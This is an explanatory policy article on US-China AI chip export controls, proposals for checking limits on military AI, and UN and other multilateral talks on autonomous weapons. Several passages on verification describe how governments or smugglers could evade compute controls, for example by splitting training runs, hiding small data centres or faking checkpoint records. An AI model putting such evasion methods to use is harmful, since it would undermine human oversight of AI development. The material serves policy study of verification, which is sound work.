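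China's handling of the H200 fits this view. In March, Nvidia had purchase orders from Chinese companies and was starting production to fill them. The Star reported that the companies later told Nvidia they could not complete the purchases. The Standard reported that Chinese policymakers see dependence on American chips as a supply chain weakness. If China is stopping its own companies from buying the chip, it will not give up much for permission to buy more.

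The companies themselves are more worried. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". By May, shortages of computing power had already forced many Chinese AI services to ration access. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%.

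If Washington enforces the rule strictly, the lost computing power may make legal chips more valuable to Beijing again, but it would also strengthen the argument in Beijing that China should never depend on American suppliers. Which effect is larger depends partly on how quickly Huawei and others can increase production.

Beijing might still concede a lot for technology better than the H200. It would like Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and would probably like the machines for making advanced chips even more. But a factory with those machines could produce chips for years, so selling them would be the hardest concession for Washington to reverse and would give up most of its influence at once.

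### What limits Washington's choices

Nvidia has lobbied for years to sell more chips to China, but this doesn't help a bargain, because the company wants the sales whether or not Beijing promises anything. Washington also cannot offer sales it has already allowed in exchange for limits on AI use. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. The department cleared Tencent to buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba to buy half as many, although the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies.

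In 2025 Nvidia also led a campaign, with White House backing, to remove a chip measure from the annual defence bill. The measure would have let American customers buy AI chips before Chinese customers could. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored it, told Huang at a hearing on 3 December that Nvidia had spent $5 million to defeat it.

A report that US officials suspected a woman close to Huang of working for Chinese intelligence increased support in both American parties for tighter chip controls. China rejects the report. Huang resigned in November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told Bloomberg that Trump's support for Huang reassured Beijing because it showed that the president believes in selling technology to China.

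Cabinet members have taken different positions. Bessent leads the AI talks with China, yet Politico reported that he pushed through the November rule. Lutnick's department, which issued the rule, had approved the H200 sales and was being criticized as too lenient. On 23 November, the department blacklisted Megaspeed, the company Bessent had complained about, and six others in Southeast Asia. According to Mint, when Bessent was asked on CNBC whether the cabinet disagreed over China, he said that everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions.

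This makes it hard for Chinese negotiators to know whose promise counts. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told reporters that officials in Beijing blame the latest controls on divisions inside the administration, which gives them a reason to protect their relationship with Trump himself. Zhou makes a similar point more politely, saying that American agencies have "different practices".

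But Trump cannot bind Congress. After the November rule, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Democrats, who take control of both houses in January, have promised to investigate the administration and Nvidia.

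On 3 December, three bills on chips cleared the last obstacle to being added to this year's defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The bills are not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwells to China for at least 18 months. It would also write limits on remote access into law.
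- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would direct the administration to negotiate with allies over chipmaking machines, then extend American controls to foreign suppliers. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China.

The first of these bills would stop Trump from offering China Blackwells in a negotiation. He has said repeatedly that he does not want China to have them, so the bill would not change his present policy. He could still offer Xi the H200, which Beijing has mostly declined to import.

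## Could each side check that the other keeps its promise?

A government can count chips as they arrive, but it has no comparable way to check a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions. A drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that attacks by itself. As Kallenborn explains in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), autonomy may be just a setting on a weapon that soldiers otherwise operate by remote control.

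Suppose Chinese inspectors visit an American base, read a drone's control program and confirm that it will not fire without an operator's command. Technicians could load a different version an hour after the inspectors leave. Few armies would allow the visit anyway, because reading the program would help the inspectors work out how to deceive the drone. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018), a group of academics that campaigns against autonomous weapons, considers it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option.

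Limits on nuclear weapons were easier to check than limits on AI use would be. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could pick a missile, and the country that owned it would open the nose and show them the warheads under covers, so they could count the warheads without learning their design. A country that wanted many more missiles would also have needed more silos or submarines, which take years to build.

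Biological weapons are a closer comparison for military software. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites research that contrasts missile silos with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing inspection system, partly because the same equipment can serve peaceful or military purposes and partly because governments disagreed over commercial secrets and export controls.

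### Checking an attack afterwards

Inspectors cannot establish beforehand what a drone will do, so some researchers propose checking afterwards what it did. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) describes a method that Altmann and Mark Gubrud first proposed in 2013. The operator's console would record each attack, including the pictures on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands. The weapon would separately record when it fired. Each army would keep both recordings.

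A computer would then calculate a short code, called a hash, from each recording. Changing a single bit of the recording would change the code, but nobody could reconstruct the recording from the code. The console would send its code to the weapon straight after the attack, which would help show that the two were in contact at the time. An international body would collect the codes during visits. Months later, it could ask for some of the original recordings, recalculate their codes and compare them with the ones it had collected.

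The method would expose an officer who approved thirty targets in twenty seconds, because the recording would show how long the officer looked at them. But it covers only uncrewed weapons, so it would miss a target list that software wrote for crewed aircraft. A government could also keep some drones out of the scheme or refuse to hand over an embarrassing recording. The method also wouldn't calm a crisis, because the evidence would become available only long after the missiles had arrived. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study how governments might cheat.

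A drone's wreckage and behaviour can also help show whether it acted without human control. Kallenborn suggests that a crashed drone with no means of receiving commands probably did, while one without a specialised AI chip probably could not have. If hundreds of drones react to events at once, each is unlikely to have its own operator. But military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and investigators can collect wreckage only after someone has used the weapon.

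*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers putting monitoring devices inside military systems. If the devices only monitored, either army could stop the checks at any moment and break its promise. The arrangement might still last if both sides wanted it and each could retaliate by stopping the checks on its own systems. It would be least dependable at the start of a war, when both sides would most want to know whether machines were choosing targets.

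### Why agreements focus on chips

Most detailed proposals for checking AI agreements cover the training of large models rather than their use in battle. Training needs thousands of chips, which inspectors can count and which come from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three companies make the fast memory that leading AI chips need.

Consider a training run of 10^26 operations, ten times the size of the earlier example. A good chip might manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, after allowing for time it spends waiting for data. Ten thousand of them would manage 4 × 10^18 a second, so the run would take:

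10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

With 100,000 chips it would take 29 days. A developer could use fewer chips to avoid attention, but would have to wait much longer. The table combines this calculation with Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of what an outsider could see, which they base on Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Chips | Time for 10^26 operations | What the site looks like |
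|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | Draws about 100 megawatts and is difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 290 days | Draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 8 years | Has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 79 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |

Once trained, a targeting model may run on a single server, which would be easy to hide. Counting a country's chips can therefore help inspectors judge whether it is training large models, but is little help in finding out who approves an attack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes military limits among the rules that its methods might check, but only for computing that uses thousands of chips for several months.

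### Registers of chips

A register would give every advanced chip an identity number and track it from manufacture to destruction. If a data centre in Malaysia had 5,000 chips on the register and inspectors found only 4,000, its owner would have to explain where the other 1,000 went. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) thinks engineers could build such a register fairly soon, without new fundamental research.

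A register started today would have trouble covering chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips each.

Chips made in China are a further problem. Washington can learn a good deal about TSMC's production, but it would need declarations from Beijing or inspectors in the factories to know what Huawei's suppliers make. An honest declaration would also reveal to a rival how much computing power China has, who owns it and how quickly it is growing.

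### Location checks

Timing a chip's replies can help to prove where it is. Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore. A server there sends one of them a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Light travels about 300 km in a thousandth of a second, and no signal can go faster. If the reply arrives within four thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 600 km away. If the chip were in Shanghai, the reply would take at least 25 thousandths of a second.

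A smuggler could make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but not closer. To fool the server, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and use it on a device in Singapore. Keeping the chip offline would be simpler, although a chip that stopped answering would attract suspicion. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The network would reveal where a country keeps its chips, possibly including at military sites, but not what the chips are doing.

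### The Chip Security Act and the "backdoor" dispute

The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills now before Congress, would add checks of this kind to American export controls. The Commerce Department would set the tracking requirement, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached forbidden users, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports.

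Besides automatic signals, the bill would accept inspections or sworn statements from companies, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), a Spanish-language report that draws on MIT Technology Review. A sworn statement is much easier to fake than a signal that must arrive within a few thousandths of a second.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The bill is set to become part of the final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress still has to pass and Trump has to sign.

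The chip industry has disagreed about whether tracking would work. In March, an industry association that includes Nvidia called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm his account. On 30 November, it said it would require some foreign data centres to use its own tracking tool, which already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

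Beijing had objected long before that. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 on 31 July 2025, about two months after members of Congress introduced the bill, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. It also said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature, and asked the company to explain the risk of backdoors and provide evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later it said in a statement that they also had no kill switches or spyware.

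The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and it had a commercial reason to discourage people from buying American chips. But its worry about the future had some basis. A chip that regularly contacts an American server can show Washington where China's data centres are, and if the server can also disable the chip, Washington can shut those data centres down.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill of the same name, says the bill forbids kill switches. But the passage it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring one. Foster plans to go further next year by proposing that advanced chips must verify a licence before they can connect, so whoever issued the licences could block a chip from connecting by withholding one.

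American officials would be very unlikely to accept the reverse arrangement, in which Chinese chips in Texas reported their location to Beijing. The Chip Security Act would help enforce American rules on exported chips, but it would give China no information about chips that stay in the United States, so a mutual agreement would need another way to check compliance. Some researchers propose chips that would shut down only if several governments approved, but nobody has worked out in detail how those governments would share the decision.

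### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors in a data centre can count chips, see how cables connect them and confirm that the owner has switched some off. Ansari considers such inspections technically possible now. But inspectors cannot tell by looking at a rack whether it is training a model or forecasting the weather.

Inspectors also have to know which building to visit. In one study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can still find most sites with 10,000 chips if nobody is trying to hide them. If a government is trying to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undiscovered sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

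A secret site with 10,000 chips could complete the run of 10^26 operations in under ten months. A developer might also divide the work among several smaller sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are small compared with leading ones, but the method is improving.

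Inspections can reveal more than whether a country is keeping an agreement. The same chips may serve a commercial chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day. Daley warns that inspectors could learn how quickly a country can bring computing power into use, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory organises its work.

Better analysis makes this worse, because software that can find a forbidden training run can also be used to extract secrets from harmless records. The country under inspection then shares less, its rival becomes less certain that it is complying and demands more access, and the fear of spying grows. Daley compares this with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. They could not agree, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to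 detect from abroad.

Governments have accepted intrusive checks when they were frightened enough. AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University in Sweden, concludes that the most durable verification systems arose when rivals had everything to lose from secret cheating and no other way to discover it. The current US and Chinese governments have shown little sign of seeing AI that way.

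### Records of what the chips computed

A data centre could keep a log of its work, which in its simplest form would list each job, its purpose and its size. A developer could hide a large training run from such a log by splitting it into many jobs that looked unrelated, as Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

A stronger version would let inspectors repeat part of the calculation. During training, the computer would save the model's numbers at regular intervals, along with the data and settings it used. Inspectors would pick an interval at random, start from the saved numbers, repeat the training and see whether they got close to the next saved set. If a developer had faked 50 out of 1,000 intervals and inspectors repeated 50, they would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one fake.

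This would show that the developer had described the declared run honestly, but not that it had declared every run. Inspectors could look for undeclared runs by comparing the declared work with the site's electricity use. A large gap would suggest hidden calculations, but the comparison would not reveal chips in another building.

The saved numbers are the model itself, so anyone who stole them would have the product of months of work. Researchers therefore suggest repeating the calculations on a small cluster that both sides guard and neither can secretly alter. Building one would be difficult because each side would worry about the other's chips in it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without relying on processors that both sides trust. Inspectors would still need other tools to tell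 from those records whether the developer had followed the rules.

None of these methods is ready for use between hostile governments. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have them. Baker and colleagues are hopeful about monitoring devices attached to existing chips, but say engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the technologies. The US would also have to negotiate with China over chips made there.

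### Whistleblowers

People who work on a secret project know what it is for, so a whistleblower could report things that no chip register would show. An engineer might reveal a hidden data centre, or an officer might reveal that a commander routinely approves target lists without reading them. Whistleblowing is the only one of these methods that could directly expose a breach of the Shenzhen understanding.

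Whistleblower programmes need little new technology. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to protect and reward people who report violations of export controls to the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The House has not yet passed it. The bill is meant to catch smugglers, but an international agreement could include similar protections and rewards.

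Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. A government can limit a secret to a small group and punish anyone who talks. A Chinese engineer who contacted a foreign inspector would risk a trial for espionage, and an American who revealed a classified weapons programme could go to prison. Whistleblowers may also reveal more than inspectors need, or invent a story for the reward.

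Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect people to come forward because governments would sign a strict agreement only if many people were already worried about AI. Their reasoning seems reasonable for a ban on a technology that scientists fear. It is less convincing for a rule about target lists, which an officer might see as paperwork that gets in the way of winning.

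### Models that need less computing power

An agreement based on the amount of training would soon run into another problem, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These included some of the world's most capable models at release, and an agreement that covered only training runs above 10^26 operations would have missed them.

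Negotiators could choose a lower limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. But each time the limit is cut tenfold, a developer needs only a tenth of the chips to break it in the same time. A site with 1,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach a limit of 10^25 operations, and the container with 100 chips would take just as long to reach 10^24.

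Developers can also improve a model after its main training, for example by training it further on a stronger model's answers or giving it more time to work on each question. A rule about the size of one training run would not cover much of this. But Kaplan regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A count of a country's chips would therefore still be a useful rough guide to how fast the country could advance, though not to how capable any particular model was.

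Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A company would not go past a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Pretraining loss is a closer measure of what a model can do than a count of operations, but Kaplan points out that it leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A foreign government would also need access to the model to check the figure.

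### What is possible without inspectors

Both armies could publish more of their rules. Kallenborn notes that an army has to fit autonomous weapons into its training, organisation and orders, so its published policies are some evidence of how it plans to fight. China could publish an equivalent of the American directive on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could publish any new version of its own. A government can ignore its published rules, but its officers will have trained on them, and some would notice if it did.

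The two governments could also define their terms together, starting with "major" and "involved". Discussing specific cases, such as whether an officer who has twenty seconds to review thirty targets counts as involved, would work better than searching for perfect wording. An agreed answer would give both sides the same standard for examining a suspicious attack, though it would not prove that either army was following the rule.

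Altmann recommends that governments exchange basic information about their remotely controlled weapons and let foreign observers watch manoeuvres, as many European countries have done with conventional forces. American observers could watch a Chinese crew wait for approval before its drones attacked. The crew might behave differently in a war, but the visit would show that it had the equipment and training to wait.

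Daley suggests joint technical tests before the governments decide what to put in a treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later used its work in the 1996 test-ban treaty. AI is changing too fast for that timetable, so he proposes short rounds of testing. These could begin with each country working separately or with unofficial experts. One team could hide a training run in a test data centre and another could look for it, recording whether they found it and what else they learned while looking.

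## Could a wider group of countries agree on limits to military AI?

On the night after Bessent's interview about Shenzhen, a United Nations conference on autonomous weapons was in its last hours in Geneva. The United States was among the countries opposing binding rules there. Other governments care about the result because a limit that only the United States and China accepted would not cover Russia, Israel, Türkiye or anyone else who builds armed drones.

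### Voluntary declarations

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it with other governments that autumn. Countries that join promise to review the legality of military AI, test it, train its users not to trust it too readily and keep the ability to switch it off. The promises are not legally binding. The Pentagon had to change little to meet them because its own directive already required much of this. By late 2024, 58 countries had joined, but China and Russia had not.

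The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). These summits also produce non-binding texts, and fewer governments have signed as the texts have become more specific.

| Summit | What the text asks | Who joined | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Responsible use of military AI, in line with international law | About 60 countries | Joined | Joined |
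| Seoul, September 2024 | Practical steps, including human control over nuclear use | About 60 countries | Joined | Did not join |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, sharing of information on oversight | 35 of 85 countries present | Did not join | Did not join |

Like the American review of 2022, the Seoul text called for human control over both the decision to use nuclear weapons and the warning and advice behind it. China declined to sign, but two months later in Lima it accepted a sentence that covered only the decision, perhaps partly because the scope was narrower.

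In A Coruña, Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, compared the governments' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would gain if both held back but fears being the only one to do so. The comparison fits the United States and China better than most of the 50 countries that did not sign, because few of those countries are in an AI arms race.

### Votes at the United Nations

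Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly and none has a veto, so the Assembly's resolutions are a good guide to what most governments want, though they do not bind any country's military. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each draft resolution in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually confirms the result in December.

The broadest of the texts covers military AI in general and calls only for informal talks in Geneva. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a vote of 167 to 5 in December 2025, with 5 abstentions. The United States voted against the text, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. China neither voted against it nor abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not vote.

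The United States had supported the previous year's version, but its delegation now said the text risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The meeting at issue took place on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind under UN auspices. The Assembly's members backed a third annual resolution that autumn, according to the South Korean government's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*.

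The UN General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States again voted no, although it had supported the first resolution on the subject in 2023. China abstained in the 2023 committee vote, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In October 2026, the First Committee approved a stronger text, and 163 states supported its call to negotiate an instrument.

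Support was much weaker for a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, which passed in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons until countries eliminate the weapons. The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, but not China.

The United States, Britain and France opposed this, though all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. A government can make that promise and still object to a text that covers its communications systems, sets out what it should do and is written on the assumption that it will eventually disarm. The vote is therefore poor evidence that the three want to automate a launch, though it does show that they prefer to write such promises themselves.

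### What the Geneva talks produced

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. It consists of a general agreement and separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and any binding rules would probably become another protocol.

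In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, according to the United Nations' *Final report*. The elements are the possible contents of an agreement. The members left open whether it would be a treaty, a declaration or something else, so governments that opposed a treaty could help write the text.

The experts separated weapons that governments should ban from those they should regulate. The first kind are weapons an army could never use lawfully, for example because nobody could limit the harm to civilians. Armies could use the second kind under conditions, such as limits on the type of target, the area and the length of time. The general with the drones in the earlier example could probably meet such conditions.

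Much of the argument was over how to describe the human role. Some delegations wanted "meaningful human control", while the draft used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft's wording is closer to the American directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and both give an army more room to decide that very little human involvement is appropriate. At a meeting early in 2026, some participants complained that the draft no longer included agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks.

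The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's later remarks to members. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Türkiye said it would join the consensus only on the basis of its own stated interpretation of the elements, and other governments may also have had reservations.

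Even so, neither the United States nor China blocked the report. It is more detailed than anything the two have published together on autonomous weapons, and their officials could borrow from it if they ever define "major" and "involved".

### How the November conference ended

The experts' text went to a five-day review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. Around 100 countries supported regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

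An all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections, and the conference ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to the *Guardian*, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). English-language accounts of the mandate also use "elaborate".

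The difference matters because governments that agree to negotiate a treaty have accepted that they are writing law. Under the new mandate, experts have two years to develop a text and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a treaty was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. Both views are right, but the new mandate also works by consensus, so the same governments can object again in 2028.

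These accounts do not name China among the main opponents. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would affect few weapons anyone wants. Beijing can therefore sound more willing than Washington without giving up much, and nobody can test how willing it is while Russia blocks a treaty.

### How one country can block a treaty

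Under the consensus rule, the president of the conference asks whether any member objects to a proposal, and a single objection stops it. If the rule were a two-thirds vote instead, 86 of the 128 members could adopt a text. The roughly 100 supporters of regulation might well have reached that number.

The consensus rule also affects texts that nobody blocks. Supporters of strict limits know that every member must agree, so they drop their most contentious demands early, and the final text suits the least willing member. Human Rights Watch (2024) blames India, Israel, Russia and the United States for repeatedly using the process to block treaty talks. The argument for consensus is that it keeps these countries in the talks, and any limits they accepted would apply to the armies that matter most.

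Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of members (65 of 128) can call a conference to consider a new protocol. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 members that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. That is only one more than a majority, and some of those members may not vote to override Russia and the United States. The conference would also have to adopt a protocol in the same way as governments adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus, so the majority could start negotiations but might not be able to finish them.

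Supporters could also leave the convention altogether. They could negotiate through the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a treaty, or among themselves.

### What a treaty without the major powers could do

Governments negotiated a ban on landmines outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 1996 a review conference of the convention tightened its rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a separate treaty banning them, and 122 signed it in December 1997. The treaty forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer mines designed to be set off by a person. The United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan have never joined.

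The treaty still changed a lot. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Legal trade in mines almost ended, and annual recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. The United States hardly used mines after 1991 and became the largest donor to mine clearance, though it had its own reasons and had stopped exports before the treaty existed.

The treaty banning anti-personnel mines has had worse results where governments fear invasion. Russia has mined large parts of Ukraine since 2022. The United States sent mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty, in late 2024. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the treaty so that they can use mines.

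A treaty on autonomous weapons could have similar effects on trade. Members would stop buying weapons that target people without human supervision, which would shrink the market for manufacturers in countries that stayed out. Members would also have to decide whether their soldiers could fight beside an ally that used such weapons. An American commander in Europe might then have to restrict the use of some drones even if the United States had not signed the treaty.

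But mines were easier to give up than autonomous weapons would be. Most armies could manage without mines, and mines are easy to recognise. Autonomy is much harder to detect, and several large armies now consider it central to future war. Mines had also injured civilians for decades before the ban, so campaigners could show voters the results. Activists say drones that strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widespread, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Governments could act before the harm is common, but they have less evidence to persuade doubtful armies.

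### Two groupings built around supply

While countries argue over weapons at the UN, the United States and China are gathering partners for a different purpose. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with allies including Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel, Australia and Singapore, and India joined in February 2026. Its members cooperate on supplying what AI needs, from minerals to chips and data centres. They issued the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains on 15 November 2026, the day before the US government filed its rule on renting chips.

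In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China presents it as a way to share AI with countries that would otherwise fall behind. China also offers developing countries training and technical help, and in December 2024 it set up a group at the UN with Zambia to promote this work.

Chips account for much of the difference between the two offers. Washington can supply its partners with chips they cannot easily get elsewhere, and can attach conditions. So far, those conditions mostly concern keeping chips away from China. Joining Pax Silica does not exempt a country from them, since Singapore is a member and is also one of the five countries for which the November rule requires new licences.

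China cannot supply many advanced chips because its own companies are short of them. Instead, it offers models that anyone can download and argues that technology should be open to all. In early December the UN General Assembly again passed a Chinese resolution on cooperation over peaceful uses of technology, and China's foreign ministry used the occasion to criticise technological barriers, China Radio International reported. China's approach appeals to countries that want AI for farming or hospitals, but many of them will run Chinese models on American chips, so they have reason to stay on good terms with both sides.

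A vote on civilian AI in November 2026 shows that demand for access is strong but divisive. Russia proposed a text that called for wider access for developing countries and warned against a monopoly by a few companies and states, according to the Russian technology site CNews. A UN committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after American and European objections (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). The text excludes military uses.

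Neither grouping has taken a unified position on military AI. South Korea belongs to Pax Silica, but it co-wrote the UN resolution on military AI that the United States voted against. Russia, which sides with China in many UN disputes, opposed that resolution, while China did not. The United States could in principle offer countries chips in return for accepting limits on military AI, but it would first have to support such limits itself.

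### Britain's plan for the G20

In 2027 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". His office said it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control.

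A wider agreement has some chance of success because both presidents have already said similar things. Xi has called for human control at two summits, and Trump has spoken of guardrails. Washington and Beijing have also agreed to disclose incidents to each other, and the plan would extend this to other countries.

However, G20 leaders also work by consensus, and their declarations do not bind anyone. Trump told other leaders at APEC on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. VOA quoted him as saying "globalist" instead of "robust", and the difference would matter to Burnham. If Trump objects only to global regulators, he might accept a compact that each country carries out for itself, but if he objects to any robust rule, he would probably accept only general principles.

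None of the four published topics is specifically about weapons. Leaving weapons out could make the compact easier to agree on, since generals and arms exporters would have less to object to. But Britain would then be promising human control of AI without settling the question of weapons, where that control matters most.

### Should the great powers go first?

Washington and Beijing could agree on a rule and invite others to join later. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They presented identical drafts in 1967, other governments negotiated changes, and almost every country eventually joined. This approach would cover the two armies best able to build advanced military AI from the start, and Russia could not block the agreement by refusing to join.

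A wider group of countries could agree fairly quickly on limits to AI in nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain, France and China have all endorsed human control in some form. India told a UN committee on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The Lima sentence is almost the same, so India could sign it without changing its policy. Russia, which joined the three-power declaration but not the Lima statement, is the most important country missing.

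For other weapons, there is no written agreement yet for other countries to join, only Bessent's account. If the US and China wrote one that their militaries already complied with, getting more countries to sign it would not make it stricter.

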